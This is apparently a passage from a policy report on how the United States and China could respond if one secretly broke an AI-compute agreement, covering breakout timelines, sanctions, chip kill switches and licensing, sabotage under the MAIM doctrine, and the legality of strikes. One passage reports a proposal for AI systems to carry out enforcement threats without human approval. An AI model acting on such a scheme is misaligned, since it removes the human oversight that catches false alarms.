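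The rule that remedies don't cover past violations would be even worse. If the violator switched off the hidden cluster on day 90, it would have complied by the WTO's standards and could keep the partly trained model. An unlawful tariff stops harming exporters once a government removes it, but a model remains useful after training stops, so some penalties would have to continue until the violator deleted it.

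Compensation would also suit AI agreements poorly. Brazil could accept money for its cotton growers because their losses were mostly financial. If the injured state accepted payment for letting a dangerous training run continue, every other country would still face the danger and, like the African cotton growers, would have had no part in the deal.

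## Can a response take effect before the violator has what it wanted?

Brazil waited 12 years for a settlement over cotton subsidies. The delay cost its growers money, but the settlement was still worth having. A state that finishes training a forbidden AI model gains something that no later settlement can reliably take away, so an injured state has to compare breakout time with response time. Breakout time is how long the violator needs, after others discover the violation, to get what the agreement forbids. Response time is how long the injured state's response needs, from the same day, to take effect. In the hidden-cluster case, breakout time is about 200 days, because the other party finds the cluster on day 90 and the training run reaches its goal of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP around day 290.

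### How much fits into 200 days

The diplomatic steps can fit easily if everyone cooperates. The table puts some of the fastest deadlines and precedents in sequence:

| Step | Duration | Basis | Finished by | Training completed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | 5 days | Deadline in the MIRI draft treaty | Day 95 | 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Inspection | 1 day | Deadline in the MIRI draft, once its Council approves | Day 96 | 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> |
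| Decision to impose sanctions | 5 days | Security Council action after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test | Day 101 | 3.5×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Sanctions change the violator's behaviour | 4.4 years | Average length of successful episodes in Hufbauer and colleagues' study | About day 1,700 | 10<sup>27</sup>, reached about day 290 |

The United States or China would veto Security Council sanctions against itself, but the injured state could decide on its own sanctions just as quickly. That would leave 189 days before the violator had what it wanted, so the sanctions would have to work more than eight times faster than successful sanctions do on average. Some sanctions work in weeks, but usually when the demands are smaller.

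A negotiated settlement could come in time. The United States and Russia took 24 days to agree on what to do about Syria's chemical weapons. But the 90 days of talks allowed by the Phase One trade agreement would use up nearly half the available time, and the violator would have an incentive to prolong them. It is hard to predict how long any response will take if it depends on changing a government's mind. Cutting power to the chips works immediately, but only if someone is able to do it.

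### How the margin shrinks

The 200-day figure holds only if the violator uses the same algorithms and the same 100,000 chips throughout. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a violator that started a year later could reach the same capability with about 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

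| Change to the hidden-cluster case | Run reaches its goal | Time left after discovery on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | About day 290 | 200 days |
| Twice as many chips from the start | Day 145 | 55 days |
| One million declared chips join the run on day 90 | Day 108 | 18 days |
| The run starts a year later, with better algorithms | Day 96 | 6 days |
| The run starts two years later, with better algorithms | Day 32 | None |

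The case with a million extra chips may be the most worrying. Once the hidden cluster is discovered, the violator has less reason to keep its declared data centres within the rules, and it could use them for the forbidden run. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that attributes about 1.1 million frontier AI chips to China, and American companies own many more. The injured state therefore has to stop the hidden cluster and also keep the declared chips from completing the run.

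Better algorithms would eventually make cheating unnecessary. If the threefold yearly improvement continued for a little over two years, a developer could reach the original goal with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which the agreement permits. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better algorithms, as the MIRI draft does.

Growing computing power has a similar effect in Gan's model of a US-China pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 8.6 months after a year of compliance. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret effort would therefore be in time at first but too late a year later. An agreement with a fixed deadline for detection could become unsafe even if both countries comply.

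Some forecasters expect much shorter periods once AI systems do most AI research. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal, Plan A, in which the United States and China slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would still grow about a hundredfold by 2033 under the deal, and that a runaway burst of AI-driven progress that would once have taken a year could then take about two weeks. The six days for clarification and inspection would use up about 40% of that time. The calculation rests on a guess about how much extra chips speed up research, but even a much smaller effect would make the usual diplomatic steps too slow.

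### What a violator can give back

Chips are the easiest part of a violation to undo. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off and let inspectors or approved devices confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for monitored sites, because the operator can cut power to a whole building from one point. A state could also surrender or destroy the chips.

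A trained model is much harder to give back. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training sets, takes up about one terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a portable drive. The violator could delete every copy that inspectors know about and keep one hidden. It could later run that copy on 16 H100 chips, too few to fall under the MIRI draft's monitoring, although it could serve few users that way.

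Inspectors would therefore have to watch for use of the model as well as new training. Scher and colleagues think monitoring use is much harder, because a forbidden use may look like ordinary AI work. This is partly why they want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system.

Nobody can make engineers forget what they learned from the run. The draft suggests interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, and after a violation inspectors could concentrate on the team responsible. The violator could also hand its methods to the injured state, which would restore the balance between them without undoing the violation. But if the methods are dangerous, a second government would then have them.

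### Resuming development as a punishment

The injured state's most obvious reply is reciprocal suspension, which here means resuming its own AI development. With a million declared chips, it could match the hidden run's 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in nine days and reach 10<sup>27</sup> in 29, long before the violator's hidden cluster could. The violator would then lose its lead even if it refused to stop. To move this fast, the injured state would need staff and a training plan ready, and would have to take the chips away from paying customers.

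But the violator could also use its declared chips, which would cut the time it needs from 200 days to 18. Whether the injured state would take that risk depends on what both governments believe about the forbidden AI.

Gan's model can test whether a threat to restart development is credible. An injured state that restarts regains a share of control over the technology, but it pays for development and adds to the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each government and sole control of the technology is worth 4, which a race would split evenly. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country races and 40% if both do. With a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the state gains 0.6 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.2 by restarting. It loses 0.8, made up of 0.6 in extra development spending and 0.2 × 1 from the added risk to survival. The gain is larger, so the state would restart and the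 threat is credible.

If the injured government fears the technology more and values survival at over 3 instead of 1, the expected loss from the added risk exceeds 0.6, and restarting is no longer worthwhile. The government would then be threatening to do something it thinks would probably make its own situation worse, and the violator may know this.

If both governments instead think AI mainly confers power and ignore the risk of catastrophe, restarting gains 2 and costs 0.6. The threat to restart is very credible, but the agreement is hardly worth keeping, because mutual restraint saves each side only 0.6 in development costs, compared with a benefit of 1.5 in Gan's original example. Cheating is also more tempting, so deterring it would take a 70% chance of discovery in time, up from 32%. On Gan's assumed costs, monitoring that thorough would cost each side about 2.7, more than four times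 what the agreement saved it, so both would do better to race.

Reciprocal suspension therefore works best between governments that fear the technology enough to want an agreement but not so much that they are afraid to leave it. It works worst when a government that doesn't fear the technology cheats on one that does. A chance of discovery high enough to deter cheating can also be too low to reliably stop a state that cheats anyway. In Gan's original example, a 32% chance of discovery in time is enough to deter cheating, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

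Gan lets the injured state choose only between a full restart and waiting. A real government could do something in between. It could raise its own limit to 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the amount the violator had used by day 90, and go further only if the violator did. The higher limit could lapse after 60 days unless the government renewed it. Or the government could keep observing the training cap and suspend another obligation, such as a limit on making new chips.

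A partial suspension is easier to carry out because it adds less danger, and it gives the violator something to gain by stopping. But it is also a weaker punishment. A violator that highly valued a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP might accept its rival training a smaller one, and each matching step would bring both sides closer to a full race. Even if they stopped early, two forbidden models would exist.

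The threat is also stronger when the leading country makes it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumed that American models were about seven months ahead of China's. With that lead, the United States could resume development from ahead if China cheated, whereas China would already be behind when it responded to American cheating. China therefore has more reason to want responses that do not depend on winning a race.

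### Chips that need permission to run

Negotiators could build part of the response into AI chips before anyone cheats. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, September 2026) still described this as a proposal. Axios also found an "Agent Kill Switch" on sale, but it was company software that halted AI agents by blocking their credentials. It would not work against a government that controlled its own computers.

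Under offline licensing, each chip holds a digitally signed licence that expires. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one scheme in which a chip without a current licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. If that happened to every chip in the hidden cluster on day 90, the remaining 200 days of training would take about 55 years.

James Petrie (2025) designed a more thorough version. Thousands of small circuits spread across each chip would block essential parts of it unless they had recently received a licence, and each licence would last only days. Petrie chose licences that expire because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has shielded in an unknown place.

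Expiry also changes who can block a response. The MIRI draft mentions chips that its Executive Council could disable remotely, but the United States or China could veto a shutdown of its own chips. If both governments had to sign every renewal, either could stop the other's chips by withholding its signature. As with snapback, the accused government could no longer veto the penalty, and the other government could veto relief from it.

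It would also let a government shut down its rival's AI industry during a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that Plan A would have leaders accept a definite danger from their greatest rival to avoid an uncertain one from AI. A government might also be wrong about a violation. In either case, hospitals, banks and power companies that depended on AI would suffer.

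One remedy is to share the keys. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares shared control to distributing a veto. Suppose the United States, China and three neutral countries each hold a key, and any three can renew a licence. Neither rival could then shut down the other's chips without help from two neutral countries, but a violator would also need only two of them to keep its own chips running. Sharing the keys therefore protects against abuse but makes enforcement less certain, and negotiators would have to decide whether they feared abuse or failed enforcement more. A more modest safeguard would be to exempt chips that serve hospitals and other essential services, provided inspectors could confirm that those chips did nothing else.

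### Are the locks ready, and would China accept them?

No government could rely on such locks in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April, describes enforcement built into chips as "largely theoretical". New chips take years to design and manufacture, and replacing the old ones takes longer. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device for existing chips in under two years, but expected most of the mechanisms they examined to need years of research. Baker and colleagues warn that determined states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and that owners might have to replace insecure chips entirely.

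Locks would also miss the chips that matter most in the hidden-cluster case, because a violator would naturally build its secret cluster from older chips without locks or from chips that never entered the official records. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The missing 1.5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite would be about 300,000, enough for three such clusters. Locks would still be valuable on the declared chips. They could stop the violator from adding a million of those chips to the run, and could switch off some of its lawful AI services as a penalty, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests.

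China has already shown that it would be suspicious of a lock that only the other side controlled. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. The newsletter *Kill Switch Or Chaos?* reported that Nvidia denied its chips had a "kill switch". The questioning did not establish that the H20 contained a backdoor, and it may have served China's interest in promoting its own chipmakers. But even a suspected lock gave Chinese buyers a reason to choose domestic chips, and a real one would give them a stronger reason.

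Chinese-made chips would therefore need locks too, and American inspectors would have to trust them. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, open-source mechanisms for AI chips that every party could audit, with rules the parties would set together. That answers much of the objection about secret backdoors. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips leaving a factory matched the published design. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

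Any lock also gives attackers a target. A violator might find a way to keep its chips running without permission, and a criminal or a third country that obtained the keys might shut down chips whose owners had broken no rule. Forethought points out that a cheating government could use large numbers of capable AI systems to look for such weaknesses. Designers can reduce the danger through outside testing and divided keys, but nobody should place much confidence in a lock until people have seriously tried to break it.

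### Putting data centres within a rival's reach

Plan A combines rival-controlled switches with data centres built near the rival. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States, so neither could easily defend them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that owners would destroy their own equipment as they left rather than let the rival seize it. Each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips at home, so if the deal collapsed, the balance of computing power would roughly return to what it was before. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the plan's authors, says the aim is to make the extra progress reversible. Otherwise, a new race would begin with far more chips than the old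 one.

This addresses a real problem, since one of Kokotajlo's colleagues estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal would collapse or seriously decay within ten years. But Forethought doubts that the injured state would carry out the threat. In its reading of the plan, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as much if both had to rely on their reserves. China would therefore weaken its own position by enforcing the deal if it caught the United States cheating. The violator might also have copied its models out of the data centres beforehand.

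Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the threat without human approval. That would remove the risk that people hesitate, but also their last chance to notice a false alarm.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats the host countries, Canada and Mongolia, as convenient sites when they have interests of their own. They could demand money or security guarantees, or refuse to let two larger powers use their territory to settle disputes.

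### Deposits, staged benefits and fewer chips

A deposit would make a penalty more certain without touching anyone's computers. Each government would place money or other assets with a neutral holder, which would pay them to the injured state after a violation. In the earlier one-time example, a violator gains 100 if its cheating goes undetected and keeps 60 if it is detected. With a 90% chance of detection, a deposit of about 71 would deter cheating if payment after detection were certain. A sanction that the violator thought only 50% likely would have to take away about 142 to have the same effect.

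But somebody has to tell the holder that a violation occurred, so the parties could still dispute who decides that. The sum would also have to be very large, since the violator might accept even the $360 billion that sanctions could cost it by the end of the hidden run. After Western governments froze Russia's reserves in 2022, China would be especially wary of leaving so much money where others could withhold it.

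Delivering benefits in stages requires less trust. For example, a government could sell chips in monthly lots and release each lot only after a clean inspection. The MIRI draft uses a similar incentive by letting members keep making and using chips as long as inspectors can monitor them. Withholding the next lot is quick and doesn't require seizing assets. But it would do little to stop a training run already under way, and it can remove a state's remaining reason to comply. North Korea expelled inspectors within weeks of losing its fuel oil deliveries in 2002.

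Breakout would take longer if states held fewer chips. A state with a million H100-equivalents could openly complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in 29 days. With 100,000 it would need 290 days, and with 10,000 about eight years. If governments also dismantled the factories, Scher and colleagues think that rebuilding the infrastructure might take a decade or more. Their proposal nevertheless keeps monitored chips in use because of their economic value, but it allows the Council to limit yearly production so that no state could stockpile chips before leaving the agreement.

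If a state did have to rebuild, constructing the data centre would give others some warning. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and recommends the same notice period for leaving an agreement. That would be enough time to respond to a newcomer that still had to build, but not to a member that already had data centres and only needed to change how it used them.

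Plan A accepts more chips because extra computing power lets developers use safer but less efficient methods, and because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. Forethought leans towards limiting chips first. Governments could allow more later if verification improved, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres their economies had come to depend on.

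## Could sabotage or military force stop a violation?

Sanctions and negotiations end a secret training run only if the violator decides to stop. Sabotage and military force don't need the violator's consent and could take effect within the 200 days left in the hidden-cluster case. They are also the responses most likely to start a war, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

### The argument for mutual sabotage

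In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rival states will sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects whether or not they have signed an agreement. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. The argument has four premises:

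1. States can see when a rival's AI project threatens their survival.
2. They can disable it.
3. They would rather accept the risks of disabling it than let it succeed.
4. Each state expects this of the others, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors deny calling for attacks, but they want governments to make the standoff more stable. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that it would be good if they did.

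### Seeing a project and disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that spying on foreign AI developers is ordinary intelligence work and that security at most AI companies is lax. But a spy may learn how many chips a rival has and still misjudge how close it is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous. That is true, but a misjudgment does more harm when the policy is to attack because of it.

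They also say that sabotage would be justified against an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. If it turns out to be faster, they say, better monitoring could let states commit to earlier red lines.

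On the second premise, they argue that frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and money away from development. Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts that this is enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

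The hidden cluster is a much easier target because it is in one place. But destroying it on day 90 might make the situation worse. If the violator had a copy of the partly trained model and moved the work to a million declared chips, it would finish training in about 20 days, on day 110 instead of day 290. The injured state would need to be able to stop those chips too, and Mazarr's problem of too many targets would apply again.

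*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. That balance would be hard to maintain, because companies have their own reasons to keep intruders out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if their defences improved enough, the threat would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable.

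### Would the threat deter anyone?

Hendrycks and Khoja think states would take great risks to stop a rival from gaining sole possession of superintelligence, because the rival might then be able to overcome their nuclear deterrents. James Fearon is more sceptical, arguing in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat.

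A government's willingness to attack would also depend on how large and sudden an advantage it expected its rival to gain, and nobody can settle that question in advance. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement by AI could quickly turn a small lead into a large one. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

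Even a believable threat of sabotage may deter poorly. Researchers at RAND objected that a state that stops a project voluntarily ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so it might as well try. This is the same reasoning as Iklé's "tails we're even." In the one-time model, where undetected cheating is worth 100, suppose sabotage stops the project 90% of the time and does no other harm. Cheating is then worth 10 on average, minus the cost of the project. At the price MIRI cites, the hidden cluster's chips would cost about $3 billion, which is very little for a government that expects a decisive lead in AI.

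Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if a state carries on with the violation. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. It would also reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. Both effects could help an injured state, but neither amounts to deterrence.

Delaney put rough numbers on the argument, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney estimated a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, Delaney gave a 60% chance that it would carry out enough sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These estimates are one analyst's judgments,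 and the two countries' roles could be reversed.

Mazarr's strongest objection is that MAIM would be unstable. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to do so. Each would watch the other's progress for signs that it had waited too long to act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation, and say critics should not judge it by the requirements of nuclear deterrence. Their reply addresses the comparison with nuclear deterrence but does not remove the incentive to act early.

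To reduce the danger, Mazarr (2026) suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse and protect their data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience over limiting the pace of AI. These ideas suit a world without an agreement. Under an agreement, dispersed and protected data centres would be harder to inspect as well as to attack, which would help a state that cheated.

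*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a leading state could make an attack less likely by signalling that it won't abuse its lead. Its rival observes the signal and then decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The leader might send the signal by accepting a loss immediately, or by arranging to suffer one later if it broke its word. But Delaney notes that a state with overwhelming power could probably escape any earlier commitment.

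### What an agreement would add

An agreement could make it much clearer what would provoke a response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that a red line has to be clearly communicated, possible for others to monitor, and related to the action states want to prevent. A cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP does well on the first two criteria but less well on the third, because a run slightly above the cap may be harmless, and few governments would risk a war over one. An intelligence recursion might justify drastic action but is harder to recognise.

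Negotiators could therefore set a second, higher compute threshold for the most serious responses. If it were 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the hidden cluster would cross it around day 145. The injured state would have 55 days between discovery and that point to try everything else, and the run would take another 145 days after that to finish. But if the violator added its declared chips to the run on day 90, it would cross the second threshold within a week.

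Hendrycks and Khoja argue that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has used a cyberattack to shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows who would have attacked without the warning. They argue more convincingly that the ability to disable a forbidden project could give wary rivals a reason to accept an agreement and the inspections it needs.

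An agreement could also require notice before any attack. President Kennedy announced the naval blockade of Cuba two days before it took effect in October 1962, and Soviet ships carrying weapons stopped or turned back. Notice gives the violator a last chance to comply and lowers the risk that it mistakes a limited action for the start of a general war. But it also gives the violator time to copy its model and move its chips. A state could reduce that problem by announcing what it will do and why, but not exactly when.

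### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Most arms control treaties don't mention military attack. Scher and colleagues included it in Article XII of their draft because they think a clear threat would deter more effectively. Under the article, any party may take necessary and proportionate "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyber operations, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. They can be used against non-signatories and states that have withdrawn from the agreement.

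Protective actions are supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The draft waives this order in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". In the hidden-cluster case, sanctions would take years to work if they were as slow as past successful ones, so an injured state could easily argue that the exception applied. The exception may be unavoidable, but it greatly weakens the last-resort rule.

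The attacker must publish a statement when it acts, or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the action's protective purpose, identify the AI activities and assets it targets, state the conditions for ending it, and promise to stop once the target has met them. The attacker may not use the action to take territory or change a government. It must also limit harm to civilians where practical, but "subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the attacker's judgment.

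Finally, the parties promise not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, and not to answer it with reprisals or sanctions. A nuclear-armed violator would be under little pressure to keep this promise. It would already have broken the agreement's central rule, and its citizens might have died in the attack. It could also retaliate and claim to be keeping its word, because the promise covers only actions that meet the draft's requirements. It could say that the evidence was poor or the strike disproportionate, and if it was the United States or China, it could block the Executive Council from ruling otherwise.

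The promise might still help a leader who wanted to avoid a war, because a government that had agreed in advance to permit limited strikes would find it easier to explain why it was not striking back. This is more plausible after covert sabotage than after a missile attack that killed many people.

### Does self-defence cover an attack on a training run?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defence or when the Security Council authorises it. Article XII of the draft relies on the self-defence exception, citing Article 51 of the Charter, which preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". The draft adds that the speed of superintelligence may make pre-emptive action necessary.

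Many lawyers accept that a state may use force in self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test dates from 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no choice of means. In 2004 a UN panel on security threats accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state facing a more distant danger should take its case to the Security Council.

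An unfinished training run is well outside this rule. Training a model is not an armed attack, and the violator may have no plan to use the model for one. Some governments, including the American and British, treat an attack as imminent if there may be no later chance to prevent it. An injured state could rely on that view only if it had evidence that an attack was coming. If the state instead fears that the violator will lose control of the system, nobody is planning an attack.

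Hendrycks and Khoja say that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war. International law offers little support for this. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that no rule limits a state's armaments except those the state has accepted. An AI agreement would supply such a rule. Other states could lawfully respond to a breach with countermeasures short of force, but the breach itself would not be an armed attack.

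The parties could argue that any state that signed Article XII had consented to the strikes. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can consent in advance to force that it opposes when the time comes, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. An attack on a state that never signed could not rely on consent, so either the draft's claim of self-defence would have to succeed by itself or the Security Council would have to approve the attack.

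Some sabotage may fall below the level of force. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, treated Stuxnet as a use of force because it physically damaged equipment. An operation that only interrupted a training run might not count as force, so an injured state could have a better case for calling it a countermeasure. The operation would still have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.

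### What earlier attacks achieved

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

Israel's 1981 raid destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor but did not end Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had no firm weapons programme. After the raid, Saddam Hussein approved a secret programme to enrich uranium, which was technically harder than using plutonium from a reactor but easier to hide. By the time the Gulf War began in 1991, the programme employed several thousand people but had not produced a bomb.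 Bombing during the war missed important parts of the programme, which inspectors later found and dismantled.

Iraq went another ten years without a bomb after the raid, but it is unclear how much of that delay the raid caused, because French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to use Osirak for weapons. Israel also could not have known that Iraq would invade Kuwait in 1990 and bring on the war that exposed the secret programme.

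Israel's attack on Syria had a better outcome. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged was very likely a nuclear reactor. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it tried to build another. Syria had depended on North Korean help, and civil war began there in 2011. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018, and its silence probably made it easier for President Assad to do nothing. That is a reason to doubt the MIRI draft's requirement of a public statement, which is meant to prevent abuse but could also make retaliation more likely.

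Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly in a joint American and Israeli operation. It disabled about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months and went on to enrich more uranium than before. Sabotage may work less well the second time, once the target knows what to look for. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open question whether states could repeatedly sabotage an AI project.

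In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann looked at the wider record and found that some attacks on nuclear facilities delayed the target's progress, either by destroying something essential or by leading other states to restrict what they sold to it. Only the Syrian case looks much like a government giving up its aim rather than just being delayed, and the civil war makes it hard to say how much the bombing contributed.

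An attack can also leave the attacker knowing less about the programme. Inspectors left Iraq just before American and British bombing in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. The 2025 strikes on Iran have left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium. Scher and colleagues cite both campaigns as precedents for protective actions, but neither is encouraging for an agreement that depends on inspection.

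Delay could be more useful in the hidden-cluster case if the injured state used the time. If covert sabotage destroyed a month of work, the run would finish around day 320, and negotiators would have an extra month. But if the violator discovered the sabotage, it might put more effort into the project, as Iraq did, and use its declared chips. The United States and China could also recover more easily than Syria, because both have skilled engineers and large numbers of chips elsewhere.

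### When the violator has nuclear weapons

Iraq, Syria and Iran could not answer an attack with nuclear weapons. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* includes a simple formula for a first strike in a nuclear standoff. With probability π the attacker avoids retaliation and gains V. Otherwise it suffers D, the damage from nuclear retaliation. The attack itself costs I in either case. Striking is therefore worthwhile only if:

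V > [I + (1 − π)D]/π

In the paper, π is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can respond. An attack on data centres would leave the arsenal untouched, so here π is the chance that the violator chooses not to use it. Take I = 5 and D = 1,000, which are invented values:

| Chance of avoiding nuclear retaliation (π) | Gain needed to justify an attack (V) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 15 |
| 95% | 58 |
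| 90% | 117 |
| 50% | 1,010 |

Article XII's promise of no reprisals would be valuable if it raised π, the probability that an attack draws no reprisal, from 90% to 95%, because the gain needed to justify an attack would fall by half. That would also make states more tempted to attack on weak evidence.

Past cases give some idea of how governments see these risks. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but decided against it. The Soviet Union considered an attack in 1969, when China had a small arsenal, and also held back. But nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025. Neither attack led to nuclear retaliation, but Russia was already at war with Ukraine, and the United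 States was pressing Israel to stay out of the Gulf War.

Rendall and colleagues, citing Burdette and Demelash's RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop an apparently harmless activity. They add that either might risk war to prevent a decisive loss of power, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy chose a blockade over air strikes. The blockade put pressure on the Soviet Union, but the two sides still had to negotiate an end to the crisis. The Soviet Union removed the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

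Covert sabotage carries less risk than a missile strike because the victim can pretend that nothing happened. But the victim may not be able to tell whether intruders in a data centre's network want to interrupt a training run or disable military systems that use the same computers. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack may seem more threatening than the attacker intended. Building large data centres away from cities and military bases, as Delaney suggests for those who favour MAIM, would reduce deaths from an attack and the chance that the victim misjudges its purpose.

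## What could the United States and China do if the other broke an AI agreement?

Because using force against a nuclear power is dangerous, the United States and China would probably answer a broken AI agreement with economic pressure first. Each controls goods the other needs. American companies and their foreign partners dominate the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them, while Chinese companies refine most of the minerals that go into magnets, electronics and weapons. But the two governments already restrict these goods for other reasons, so each has less left to threaten if the other cheats.

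### What exists in December 2026

Talks on AI resumed after President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. At a second summit in Washington in September, they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) In the hidden-cluster case, the injured state could use the channel to ask about a suspicious site. But as the two governments have described it, the channel is for exchanging information and gives neither side a right to an answer or an inspection.

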